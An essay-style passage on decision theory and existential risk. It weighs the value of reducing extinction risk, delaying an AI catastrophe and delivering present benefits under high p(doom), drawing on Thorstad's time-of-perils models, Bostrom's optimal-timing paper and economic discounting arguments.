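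A long shot can be reasonable even if it will probably fail. Joe Carlsmith's *On expected utility* considers a choice between saving one life for certain and having a 1% chance of saving 1,000, and defends the gamble. If each of the 1,000 people is equally likely to be the one saved for certain, each has a 0.1% chance of living under the safe option and a 1% chance under the gamble, so all of them should want the gamble. But if enough lives are at stake, the same reasoning also favors gambles with a one-in-a-billion chance of success or less, with no obvious place to stop.

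One response is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold, such as one in a million. This doesn't favour the health programme at 99% doom, because survival has a 1% chance with or without the rival project, which is far above the threshold. To favour the programme, the rule would have to ignore small changes in probability, but then its answer would depend on how the work is divided. Twenty projects that each add half a chance in a million would all be ignored, although together they add ten in a million and beat the programme. Kollin and colleagues note that rules that ignore unlikely outcomes can also rank options in a circle and can favour an option that does worse in every possible state.

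It seems better to distrust the estimate. The chance that one vote decides an election is tiny, but the estimate of it comes from models that people can check against past elections. The survival effects in the microdoom post come from multiplying a few guesses together, and could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Someone who sees a claimed effect of 10 in a million, and thinks there is a 90% chance that the whole model is worthless, should count it as 1 in a million. If survival is worth 240 billion life-years, this discount makes the health programme the better choice. If survival is worth 10^16 life-years, the discount would have to be about a factor of 100,000 for the programme to be better.

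Buchak's theory, which gives extra weight to worse outcomes, allows caution without a threshold. If a probability p again gets a weight of p², a small extra chance of escaping a nearly certain doom counts for very little. When the chance of survival is 1%, raising it by 9.9 in a million adds only about 0.2 in a million to its weight. The rival project is then worth about 48,000 life-years, while the programme is still worth a million, because the people it saves get their ten years even in the worst case. A person this cautious prefers the programme once the chance of doom exceeds about 95%, compared with 99.6% for someone who follows expected value.

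The same caution makes prevention more attractive when doom is unlikely. If survival has a 90% chance, any increase in that chance counts for 1.8 times its size. Many people feel this way about risk. They will give up a lot to protect a future they expect to have, and much less for a slim hope of escaping disaster. It is less clear that a government may be this cautious with other people's lives, because the eight billion who might have survived could fairly complain that it undervalued their only chance. A very large S still outweighs this caution. When S is 10^16 life-years, even this chooser prefers the rival until the chance of doom exceeds about 99.98%.

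## What survival is worth if the danger continues

Survival is worth 10^16 life-years only if humanity stays safe after escaping the first catastrophe. If equally serious dangers keep coming, a later one will probably kill everyone. Some common reasons for a high p(doom), such as the destructive power of new technology, apply to later centuries too, so a high estimate can also lower the expected value of surviving the first catastrophe.

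### The same danger every century

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, works this out with a model he takes from Toby Ord, who puts the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Every century of human life has the value v, and every century carries the same probability r of extinction. A century counts only if humanity survives it. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on:

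value of the future = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

If r is 20%, the whole future is worth only four centuries of human life. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose that a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and does nothing about later risks. It raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. Surviving gives people this century plus the future just calculated, which comes to v + v(1 − r) ÷ r, or v ÷ r. That is the value of survival, S, so the policy is worth

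Δq × S = (f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v

The value of halving the risk does not depend on how large the risk is. Halving a 20% risk is worth half a century of human life, and so is halving a 2% risk. When the risk is high, the policy removes more of it but protects a shorter future, and the two effects cancel exactly.

A policy that cuts extinction risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. Its value is f × v ÷ r, where f is here the absolute cut, v is the value of one century, and r is the risk per century. Going from 20% to 19% is worth a twentieth of a century, while going from 2% to 1% is worth half a century. Thorstad concludes that, contrary to what most people assume, the case for reducing extinction risk is strongest for optimists.

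For the path argument, the important result is that f × v can't be larger than v. Removing all of this century's risk would be worth one century of human life, so this century's welfare and this century's survival are comparable in size. Making life 1% better for the whole century is worth about as much as cutting the risk from 20% to 19.8%. (In Thorstad's version the improvement counts only if humanity survives the century, which reduces its value by a fifth. If extinction comes at the end of the century instead, the improvement counts in full and the cut in risk is still worth f × v.)

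With eight billion people, v is 800 billion life-years. If the probability of doom is 99% in this century and every later one, S is about 808 billion. The project that multiplies the odds of survival by 1.001 is then about eight times as good as the programme that saves 100,000 people from a fatal disease, compared with nearly a hundred thousand times as good when S was 10^16. The project is still the better choice here, but continuing danger makes the comparison close enough that a modest error in the project's estimated effect could reverse it.

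Later centuries might be worth more than this one, because more people could be alive and their lives could be better. Thorstad considers linear growth, in which the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, and quadratic growth, in which it is worth a hundred times as much. A proportional cut in this century's risk is then worth f × v ÷ r under linear growth and f × v × (2 − r) ÷ r² under quadratic growth. The table shows the value of a 10% cut.

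| Growth in value | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 0.2% per century |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | about 75 million v |

Growth makes survival more valuable in both columns, but far more so for the optimist, who expects humanity to survive until the best centuries arrive. The cubic row is the hardest for Thorstad to answer, because a 10% cut there gains sixty centuries. Humanity could grow that fast by settling space in every direction at a steady speed. Thorstad replies that demographers expect the population to shrink, and that the expansion would have to begin soon to make much difference. At a 20% risk per century, humanity has only about an 11% chance of lasting ten centuries.

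A policy might also reduce the risk in every future century, perhaps by founding an institution that lasts. Without growth, permanently cutting a 20% risk per century by 10%, to 18%, is worth five ninths of a century, and cutting it by 90%, to 2%, is worth 45 centuries. It is hard to name a policy that could achieve the 90% cut.

### If the danger passes

Thorstad's simple model uses the same number for the risk this century and the risk afterwards. If they can differ, a proportional cut in this century's risk is worth

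f × v × (risk now ÷ risk later)

Reducing the current risk is more valuable when that risk is high, but less valuable if the risk will also be high later. Someone can be very pessimistic about this century and still have good reason to value survival, if they expect the danger to pass.

The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a period the time of perils. Suppose it lasts one century and carries a 20% risk, which then falls to 0.1% per century. Cutting the 20% risk by a tenth is worth 0.1 × v × (0.2 ÷ 0.001), or 20v. If the risk stays at 20% in later centuries, the same cut is worth 0.1v, which is 200 times less. The next table covers longer periods of danger and other levels of later risk.

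| Later risk per century | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

Humanity is very unlikely to survive fifty dangerous centuries, so it hardly matters how safe the world becomes afterwards. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first has a 64% chance of surviving and should spend heavily on precautions. The second has practically no chance, and Thorstad thinks that person would do better to spend the year as happily as possible. The path argument leads to similar advice, although precautions would still change the second person's odds of surviving each day.

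### Whether the risk will fall

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall. Pessimists think it is high because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will presumably be even more powerful. To expect the risk to fall, they need a reason to think people will get much better at controlling technology, and Thorstad examines three such reasons.

One possibility is that humanity will grow wiser, for instance by becoming more united. A country with 5% of the world's population that began to care about everyone would protect twenty times as many people. Thorstad thinks a twentyfold increase in the importance of safety falls far short of what pessimists need. The comparison is loose, because twenty times the motivation might reduce the risk by much more or much less than a factor of twenty.

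Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, additional consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of the danger, while pessimists mostly worry about technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a device that pushes asteroids away from the Earth could push one towards it. Each country also has an incentive to let the others pay for safety.

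Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at only one in ten thousand, and a colony on Mars would do little to protect it from a hostile superintelligence.

These are good reasons not to take safety for granted, but they don't show that a constant risk is more likely. When Thorstad posted a version of the argument in 2022, titled *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one commenter pointed out that the risk can't always have been 20% per century, because humans have survived for about 3,000 centuries. If it is that high now, it has risen sharply, and the commenter saw no strong reason to think it would stay there rather than fall again. Another participant replied that the risk might also rise and fall repeatedly, and that nobody can settle this without looking closely at the technology.

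Carl Shulman, whom *Time of perils* quotes, thinks technology will probably bring the risk close to zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Cheap detection and sterilisation could stop engineered diseases, and aligned AI could block misaligned AI. AI systems could also enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction indefinitely. Most of these technologies don't exist yet, and enforcing the ban this way would require people to accept a police force they might never be able to remove.

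Matthew Rendall's objection in *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024) is partly about probability. The Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, put the chance of extinction at 0.1% a year. At that rate, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving a century but less than a one in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years, a figure Rendall finds far too low. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's rate is at least ten times too high. At 0.01% a year, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 37%. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should average the two survival chances, which gives 18%. Averaging the rates first gives 0.4%, because it leaves out the possibility that the lower rate is correct.

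### A small chance of lasting safety

Some critics say that survival can be very valuable even if the risk is unlikely to fall. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation. In December 2025 Bentham's Bulldog made a similar argument in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. Suppose there is a 10% chance that near-perfect safety is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity would reach it before something else killed everyone. Together, these doubts cut the expected value of survival by a factor of 100, which hardly matters if the future could contain 10^52 people.

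A small chance of a safer future greatly raises the value of cutting risk only if that future would be extremely safe. Suppose someone gives a 1% probability to one dangerous century followed by a risk of 0.1% per century, and 99% to a constant risk of 20%. A 10% cut is then worth 0.01 × 20v + 0.99 × 0.1v, or about 0.3v. That is three times the value under constant risk, but less than a third of the value of one century. If the later risk were one in a million per century instead, the same cut would be worth about 200v.

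Thorstad pressed this point later that month in *Epistemics (Part 10)*. The versions of the hypothesis that produce enormous values combine four claims:

- the risk is very high now, perhaps 10 to 20% this century
- it will drop within a few centuries
- it will drop by a factor of 10,000 or 100,000
- it will then stay low for a million or even a billion years

He sees no obvious reason to give the combination a probability of 1%, or even one in 100,000. Anyone can invent a future with huge stakes, such as one in which everybody is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, but most such futures deserve almost no credence.

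He also objects to accepting large reductions repeatedly. In a podcast transcript posted in the thread *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (Mathers, 2025), he imagines an opponent whose case for the long-term future starts out 10^10 or 10^15 times as strong as the case for helping people now. The opponent gives up a factor of 10^8 for doubts about future population and 10^9 for doubts about falling risk. Each reduction looks small enough to accept, but together they come to a factor of 10^17, which more than cancels the original advantage.

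Yetter-Chappell replied that his point was about how expected value works, and that his 1% was only an illustration. Thorstad's original paper had called the arguments for falling risk inconclusive, which doesn't make its probability negligible. He added that the Christmas carols were far less credible than a fall in risk. That seems right, because people want to survive and will work to reduce the danger, whereas nobody is working towards the carols. The first of Thorstad's four claims also shouldn't count against a pessimist in this argument, because the pessimist already accepts it.

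The claim about a billion years is much harder to defend, but survival can be worth a great deal without it. Rendall puts the probability that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10%. If "long-term" means only that the risk falls to 0.1% after this century, and the alternative is a constant 20%, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth between 1.1v and 2.1v. To match the higher figure, a reform would have to make this century about three times as good. Rendall admits that his percentages are subjective, but to get back to a figure near 0.1v, someone would have to be very confident that the danger will continue.

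### One dangerous transition

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the dangerous period, saying it raises too many questions for one paper. For most of today's p(doom) estimates, that possibility matters most.

Rendall distinguishes dangers that last from dangers that come with a transition. Nuclear weapons could kill people in any year they exist. Superintelligence might kill everyone when it arrives, but if it doesn't, that danger may be over. Some of the uncertainty is about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all, and humanity doesn't face that question afresh each century. If a benign superintelligence gained a permanent lead over its competitors, it might remove other dangers too.

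A p(doom) of 90% for the transition is then compatible with low risk afterwards. If the later risk is 0.1% per century, cutting the 90% by a tenth, to 81%, is worth 90v. One participant in the Mathers thread asked why people who care about the long term but are pessimistic about alignment don't leave AI safety and donate to a malaria charity. Under Thorstad's simple model, they would have a reason to do so only if they expected the same danger to return after they survived it. They may have other reasons, such as doubting that their work helps.

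A high risk from AI lowers the value of preventing other catastrophes. In the same thread, Trammell argued that money spent on asteroid monitoring does more good in the long term than money given to the best health charity does in the short term. Another participant replied that if the near-term risk from AI is high, an asteroid survey might run for three decades and then cease to matter. If AI has a 90% chance of killing everyone by 2050, stopping an asteroid due in 2060 is worth only a tenth of what it would otherwise be.

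The value of survival also depends on how humanity survives. If researchers learn to align superintelligence, the danger might end. If governments freeze its development, people will still know roughly how to build it, and the danger will last as long as somebody could break the freeze. If a freeze has a 1% chance each year of failing and killing everyone, humanity survives for about another hundred years on average, so S is only about a century of human life. S is much larger if the freeze gives researchers time to find a permanent solution.

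More than one transition may lie ahead. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends Thorstad's models to include several "great filters", which are periods of unusually high risk, and suggests that AI could be the first. Adding a second filter reduces the value of cutting today's risk by only about a quarter. The loss is small because a later filter that humanity has an 80% chance of passing removes a fifth of the value beyond it. Ten such filters would remove almost 90% of the value beyond them.

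Muñoz Morán also considers how long a policy's effect lasts. In one example, the risk is 20% over the next century and then 0.01% a year. Halving the risk for five years is worth 28.6 years of life in a world like ours, which is a large benefit for such a short policy but far from astronomical. One dangerous transition therefore makes survival worth much more than Thorstad's simple model implies, but how much more depends mainly on what follows the transition.

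### Extinction risk and impatience

Economists usually value a future benefit less than a present one. The discount rate is the percentage by which its value falls with each year of waiting. One reason to discount is that nobody may be around to receive the benefit. If the chance of extinction is M each year, a benefit t years away counts for (1 − M)^t of its value. At 1% a year, a benefit 50 years away counts for 61%, and at 5% it counts for 8%. Thorstad notes that discounting for this reason doesn't assume future people matter less.

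*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares the yearly risk of extinction, M, with each person's own yearly risk of death, m. A selfish person multiplies a benefit by (1 − M)(1 − m) for each year of waiting, because they don't care whether everyone else dies too. For someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves, births make up for deaths, so the yearly factor is (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b), where b is the birth rate. If the population is stable, (1 − m)(1 + b) equals one, leaving only 1 − M. Having children can therefore offset the risk of one's own death but not the risk of extinction, which would kill the children as well.

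The table shows how much a benefit 50 years away counts if a person's own risk of death is 1% a year and the population is stable.

| Person | No extinction risk | 5% extinction risk a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cares only about their own life | 61% | 5% |
| Cares equally about descendants | 100% | 8% |

Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who accept that extinction is likely paradoxically make it more likely, because they become more impatient and less willing to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction. In the model, this effect depends on the risk people believe in, whatever the true risk may be. The economists allow an exception for people who believe that a particular measure will work, since they can support it and lower their estimate of the risk at the same time.

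The exception covers many cases, because people rarely support a measure against extinction unless they believe it will reduce the risk. Someone who thinks the risk is zero has no reason to support prevention, so admitting the danger can hardly make them less willing. The paradox is more convincing for slow projects. If AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone each year, an asteroid shield that takes 30 years to build has only a 21% chance of ever protecting anyone. The paradox also applies to small permanent improvements. Cutting the yearly risk from 10% to 9% lengthens humanity's expected future from 10 years to 11, while cutting it from 2% to 1% lengthens it from 50 years to 100.

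The model is untested as a prediction of what people will do. Growiec and Prettner offer it as one explanation for why governments spend so little on preventing catastrophes, but they don't measure whether anyone becomes more impatient after hearing about extinction. They cite a review of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average. For people that impatient, another percentage point would make little difference. It would matter more to governments and investors if they use rates nearer the 5% typical of economic models.

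What people should do is a separate question. It is reasonable to discount a benefit for the chance that nobody will receive it, but if a policy would change that chance, a government should include the change in its calculation instead of treating the risk as fixed. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), an earlier paper by Growiec and Prettner, finds that a planner who chooses on behalf of society and is cautious enough about risk will accept very little risk of extinction, however much faster AI would make the economy grow. The two economists want treaties and other institutions that would make governments more farsighted, and they don't recommend impatience.

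Their model gives a different result if everyone knows the date of extinction. People then discount only for the chance that they will die sooner, so the discount rate is the same whether extinction is ten years away or a thousand. Benefits after that date have no value, but extinction doesn't reduce the value of benefits before it. If humanity instead faced a 10% chance of extinction every year, pain relief nine years from now would count for only 39% of its value, since everyone might already be dead. Money kept for 20 years from now would count for 12%, since someone might still be alive to spend it. The government choosing between the clinics and the reserve knew that extinction would come in exactly ten years, so the relief kept its full value and the reserve had none.

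## An ending that is certain but whose date can move

In the example of the clinics and the reserve, humanity dies out on the same day under either policy. But people who say that extinction will happen whatever anyone does usually mean that the event is certain, and they leave the date open. Suppose that AI will kill everyone in 2035 without a treaty and in 2055 with one. The p(doom) for this century is 100% in both cases, so the treaty's survival effect is zero, but it would still give the world twenty more years.

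Those years belong to the path. If two options lead to the same ending at different dates, then:

difference = extra years × people alive × average value of a life-year + other path differences

With eight billion people alive, and each life-year worth one unit, a year's delay is worth about 8 billion life-years. A day is worth about 22 million. (Someone who measures the ending by the years it takes from people will find that a later ending takes fewer. That is the same gain, and it should enter the sum only once.)

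When doom is certain but its date can move, delay can outweigh most other differences between paths. If doom is certain in ten years, the programme that saves 100,000 people from a fatal disease is worth one million life-years. Delaying the ending by 66 minutes would be worth as much, and a year's delay would be worth 8,000 such programmes. The pain clinics are worth as much as a delay of about 20 hours.

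Some people will deny that giving eight billion people another hour each is as good as giving another ten years each to 100,000 people who would otherwise die. An hour makes little difference to anyone, and perhaps no number of such small benefits is worth as much as saving a life. This is a reasonable objection to adding up very short delays across people, but it is much weaker against a delay of a year, which would benefit each person substantially.

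Even a small chance of delay can be valuable. Across eight billion people, a one in a million chance of postponing the ending by a year adds an expected 8,000 life-years, equivalent to giving 800 people ten more years each. Any expected loss from the chance of bringing the ending forward has to be subtracted. A pause in AI development might delay the ending by less than the length of the pause, since rivals can catch up and developers may move faster afterwards.

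Whether governments would agree to a delay depends partly on how dangerous they think the technology is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose a policy on superintelligence in response to the other's. If the risk of catastrophe is above a certain threshold, which depends on how far ahead one state is, pausing is the best response even for a state that cares only about itself. In such a model, a nearly certain catastrophe is easier to postpone than a less likely one, provided that governments believe the risk is that high.

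### When delay does more harm than good

Delay is good only if the extra years are worth having. If one person in ten had a life as bad as everyone else's was good, the average value of a life-year would fall from 1 to 0.8, and a year's delay would be worth 6.4 billion units instead of 8 billion. Delay would be bad only if misery outweighed everything good in people's lives, and someone who counts the suffering of farmed animals might think it already does.

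Delaying the catastrophe can also make life worse. Suppose a government could postpone extinction from ten years away to eleven, but only through policing and shortages that made all eleven years 10% worse. The first ten years would lose 8 billion units and the extra year would add 7.2 billion, so the delay would do more harm than good. It would be worthwhile only if life got worse by less than about 9%.

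A third possibility is that the dangerous technology brings benefits nobody can get without it. Suppose superintelligence would make life twice as good for five years and then kill everyone. If an ordinary year of life counts as one unit, each person would get ten units. A ban that led to eight ordinary years before some other catastrophe would give each person only eight. But postponing superintelligence by a year would still be worthwhile, because people would have an ordinary year first and then the five good years. About 62 million people would die during the wait and lose a total of 620 million units by missing the good years, but this is far less than the gain of nearly 8 billion units from the extra year.

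That calculation changes if the superintelligence might not kill everyone. If it could instead give people 1,400 more years of life, each of the 62 million people who died waiting could lose those 1,400 years, a total of 87 billion life-years.

### Bostrom's surgery comparison

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) starts from a different certainty, that without a medical breakthrough everyone now alive will die, most of them within a few decades. About 170,000 people die every day. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say, "if nobody builds it, everyone dies."

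Critics often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for nothing. Bostrom prefers to compare it to surgery for severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several months, with a small but rising daily risk of death. The operation could kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds, it will bring many years of better health. The patient might wait for a more skilful surgeon, but could die in the meantime.

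Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, which judges outcomes by what they do to people who exist anyway and leaves out people who might be created. His reasoning then resembles the path argument, because everyone now alive will die under every option and what matters is how long and how well they live first. But this view also ignores whether anyone lives after them, so eight billion people dying one by one while their grandchildren carry on is no better or worse than the same people dying at the same ages with nobody to follow them.

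In the simplest model, people have 40 more years on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, they have 1,400, which is what they could expect if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Let x be the probability that launching it kills everyone immediately. Launching it now, instead of never, raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 97%

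The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence would give people only 20 extra years, the limit on acceptable risk falls to 33%. Even with the full 1,400 years, launching at a 99% risk leaves people with an average of 14 years instead of 40. So someone who accepts Bostrom's assumptions but is nearly certain of doom should want to delay.

In comments on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned that the model "is not meant to show" that a risk of up to 97% is acceptable. It shows only that life expectancy rises, and it leaves out who gains, who loses, and whether the thousandth year of life is worth as much as the fortieth. The warning is fair, but the paper makes the misreading easy by putting the figure in a table headed "Acceptable AI-risk".

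### How long to wait

The fuller models ask when to launch, given that safety research may reduce the risk in the meantime. Waiting a year costs the lives of people who die before the launch, but it also makes the launch safer for everyone else. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + k)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after it, and k is the rate at which research reduces the risk. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. If the risk falls by 10% a year, k is about 0.105 and the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 18.6%.

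| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | wait 7 months |
| 20% | launch now | wait 8 months | wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | launch now | wait 9.4 years | wait 3.9 years |
| 95% | wait 31 years | wait 15.5 years | wait 4.8 years |

(The paper gives 14.3 years for the 31-year entry. A reader who reprogrammed the model found the mistake, and the formula above confirms the correction.)

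A more serious weakness is the model's annual death rate of 1/40, which means that 200 million of today's eight billion people would die every year, about three times as many as the 62 million who actually do. Most people die late in life, so far fewer would die during a short wait than the model assumes. With a death rate of a little under 0.9% a year, roughly what today's population faces over the next decade, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year is about ten years instead of eight months.

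Bostrom tests several other changes:

- If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, distant centuries count for little and it is better to wait longer. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best choice changes from launching now to waiting 29 years.
- If life after a successful launch is much better as well as longer, it is better to launch sooner.
- If each extra year of life is worth less than the last, more caution makes sense. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately.
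- If ordinary medicine were about to slow ageing by 90%, existing people could wait 50 years for safer AI at less risk of death than ten years of waiting carries now.

Another model separates the time before anyone can build superintelligence from a deliberate pause afterwards. Bostrom expects research to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then test the real thing. In most of the model's scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and about six years. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a further model, safety tests provide information about the risk, so developers do best to choose a launch date based on the results instead of fixing one in advance.

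A government that consulted the model again each year would eventually launch, because the risk keeps falling. One commenter thought it would get the same advice to wait every year and postpone the launch forever, but with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years now and 8.4 years a year from now. People may still be less consistent than the model. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water, and notes that the people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting.

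### Objections to the person-affecting calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, an essay on Bostrom's paper, Häggström first objects that the paper counts only people alive today, although Bostrom's earlier work helped make future generations a central concern in ethics. Bostrom wrote on LessWrong that he wouldn't defend this person-affecting view as the correct one, but that it may be part of a more plausible view, so it is worth working out. Häggström had anticipated this reply and calls it a way to deny responsibility. A philosopher who publishes the case for speed and leaves the other half for later has still chosen what policymakers will read first. This criticism is about Bostrom's priorities and doesn't affect his calculation.

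A harder objection is that the calculation is wrong about what existing people want. Jan Kulveit, commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, pointed out that besides long and pleasant lives, people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that people also care about their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch, and that the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis. The first reply is reasonable, but the second sets aside a preference that existing people have, so anyone who cares about existing people has reason to include it.

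People disagree about how strong that preference is. One commenter noted that birth rates are falling and that survey participants, when asked in the plainest terms, did not rate extinction as uniquely bad. Another replied that people can care less about future generations than about themselves and still care about extinction, and that governments plan centuries ahead for nuclear waste.

Even a modest concern for later generations would make people wait much longer to launch. A commenter reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for those generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would drop from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. With realistic death rates, they would give up far less, because waiting about ten years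 would already be best for existing people.

Another commenter compared a 97% chance that everyone dies with a policy that certainly kills 97% of people and gives the rest 1,400 years. Average life expectancy is the same under both, and the policy guarantees that some people survive, yet almost everyone would find it monstrous. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting a technology develop, and that the lottery leaves survivors and victims with very unequal lives. Those differences are real, but the example still shows that a rise in average life expectancy is a poor test of whether to risk everyone's life.

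The average could also rise without most people gaining anything. If only 3,000 billionaires got the 1,400 years, life expectancy across eight billion people would rise by about four and a half hours. Superintelligence could lead to something worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls it. *Nick Bostrom: Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a LessWrong post about the paper, lists the neglect of such outcomes among the paper's biggest weaknesses. If servitude lasted as long as a good life and were as bad as that life is good, each percentage point of its probability would cancel one point of the probability of success. The chance of success would then have to exceed the chance of servitude by about three percentage points to justify a launch.

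The surgery comparison also assumes that the patient has no better treatment. A commenter complained that the paper gives no estimate of how likely ordinary biotechnology is to extend life within the next few decades, although Bostrom grants that such an advance could postpone the best launch date considerably. Bostrom answered, correctly, that longevity medicine has progressed slowly so far, but he also acknowledged that AI well short of superintelligence might speed it up.

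Finally, a heart patient can refuse an operation. Häggström thinks that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before launching superintelligence, and finds Bostrom's silence about consent "shockingly elitist". Bostrom had told Kulveit that one can study the effects of a choice without saying who should make it. That fairly describes the paper, but it weakens the analogy, because a surgeon who has worked out that an operation would lengthen a patient's life still needs the patient's consent.

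Bostrom's argument concerns a technology that might succeed. In that case, delay could deprive the old and the sick of their only chance of a longer life, and he is right to count them. But if doom is certain, nobody gets the 1,400 years, so the old and the sick lose no such chance by waiting.

### Every rescue as a postponement

A patient who has a successful operation will still die someday, as will people with a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Humanity will probably die out eventually too, since even a constant extinction risk of 0.1% per century makes extinction certain in the long run. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore distinguishes between avoiding extinction for a set period and avoiding it forever.

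If humanity must end some day, the first premise of the collapse argument has always been true. The argument would imply that everything before the end is trivial, including any attempt to stop humanity from dying out this century, since that would only postpone the end. Nobody draws this conclusion, just as nobody tells a doctor that saving a child was pointless because the child will die at 85.

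A defender of the collapse argument might reply that only a near ending makes the present trivial. A distant ending does leave room for far more life, and for projects that take centuries, but that is a difference in the path. The defender would also have to explain why pain relief is trivial if the ending is ten years away but not if it is a million years away, when the patients feel the same relief in both cases.

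Surviving a catastrophe and delaying one therefore differ mainly in how much time they add. Even the future of 10^16 life-years amounts to a delay of only 1.25 million years. In Thorstad's model of constant risk, removing all of this century's danger postpones extinction by a century on average, so it is worth only a century of human life.

### Delay that leaves time for a solution

A shorter delay may also give people time to prevent the catastrophe altogether. Its value then has two parts:

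value of delay = extra years on the path + Δq × S

Suppose that S, the value of survival, is 240 billion life-years, as it was when only people alive today counted. If a year's delay raises the chance of survival by one percentage point, that increase is worth 2.4 billion life-years, less than the 8 billion from the extra year itself. The increase is worth more than the extra year only if it exceeds about 3.3 percentage points. If S is 10^16, an increase of one in a million is enough. Bostrom notes that from an impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might live in the future, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk.

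This second part is no longer path value, and the ending is no longer unavoidable. For example, someone may think AI is certain to kill everyone if it arrives in 2035, but that twenty more years of research might produce a way to control it. That person considers the ending certain only if the date doesn't move.

Delay can also reduce the chance of survival. Bostrom lists many ways for a pause to backfire:

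- development moves to less careful countries or secret military projects
- computing power accumulates during the pause and makes later progress dangerously abrupt
- a pause that comes too early discredits the idea before people need it
- the measures that enforce a pause lead towards a totalitarian state

How much these dangers matter depends on how likely survival was to begin with. If humanity has an even chance of surviving, a botched pause that cuts that chance to 46% loses 9.6 billion life-years, more than a one-year delay gains. If doom is certain, a pause can't make survival less likely, so it can do harm only by making the remaining years worse or bringing the end closer.

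## Which benefits and harms still count before the end

Much of what people do brings benefits only later. They study, save for old age, plant trees and work on scientific problems that may take decades to solve. If humanity dies out first, these efforts lose some or all of their benefits, but a night without pain is worth just as much as it would be otherwise.

A survival-dependent benefit is one that people receive only if the catastrophe does not happen. If q is the probability of survival, a project is worth

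benefit before the ending + q × benefit after it

The table applies this to an ending ten years away. Each benefit would be worth 100 units if humanity were sure to survive, and the share of it that arrives within ten years is a rough guess.

| Benefit | Arrives within ten years | Value at 90% doom | Value at certain doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief from severe pain this year | 100 | 100 | 100 |
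| A meal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Schooling for a ten-year-old | 30 | 37 | 30 |
| Basic research | 10 | 19 | 10 |
| An avocado tree grown from seed | 5 | 14.5 | 5 |
| Pension savings for a 40-year-old | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Whether a benefit still counts depends more on when it arrives than on what type it is. Schooling keeps much of its value because children make friends at school and enjoy some of what they learn, and their parents have time to work. A fruit tree that takes about ten years to bear offers only shade and the pleasure of growing it until then. Pension savings are worthless to a 40-year-old if everyone will die in ten years, but a 70-year-old can still use the pension they receive each month.

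Harms divide in the same way. If the chance of doom is 90%, a chemical that would otherwise give 1,000 people cancer thirty years from now causes 100 expected cases, and if doom is certain, it causes none. A computer system that wrongly cuts off a family's welfare payments does most of its damage within months, so that harm keeps its full weight. Carbon dioxide from a data centre warms the planet for centuries, so most of its harm depends on humanity surviving. The path argument therefore gives some present-day complaints about AI much more weight than others.

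### Zeckhauser's Russian roulette

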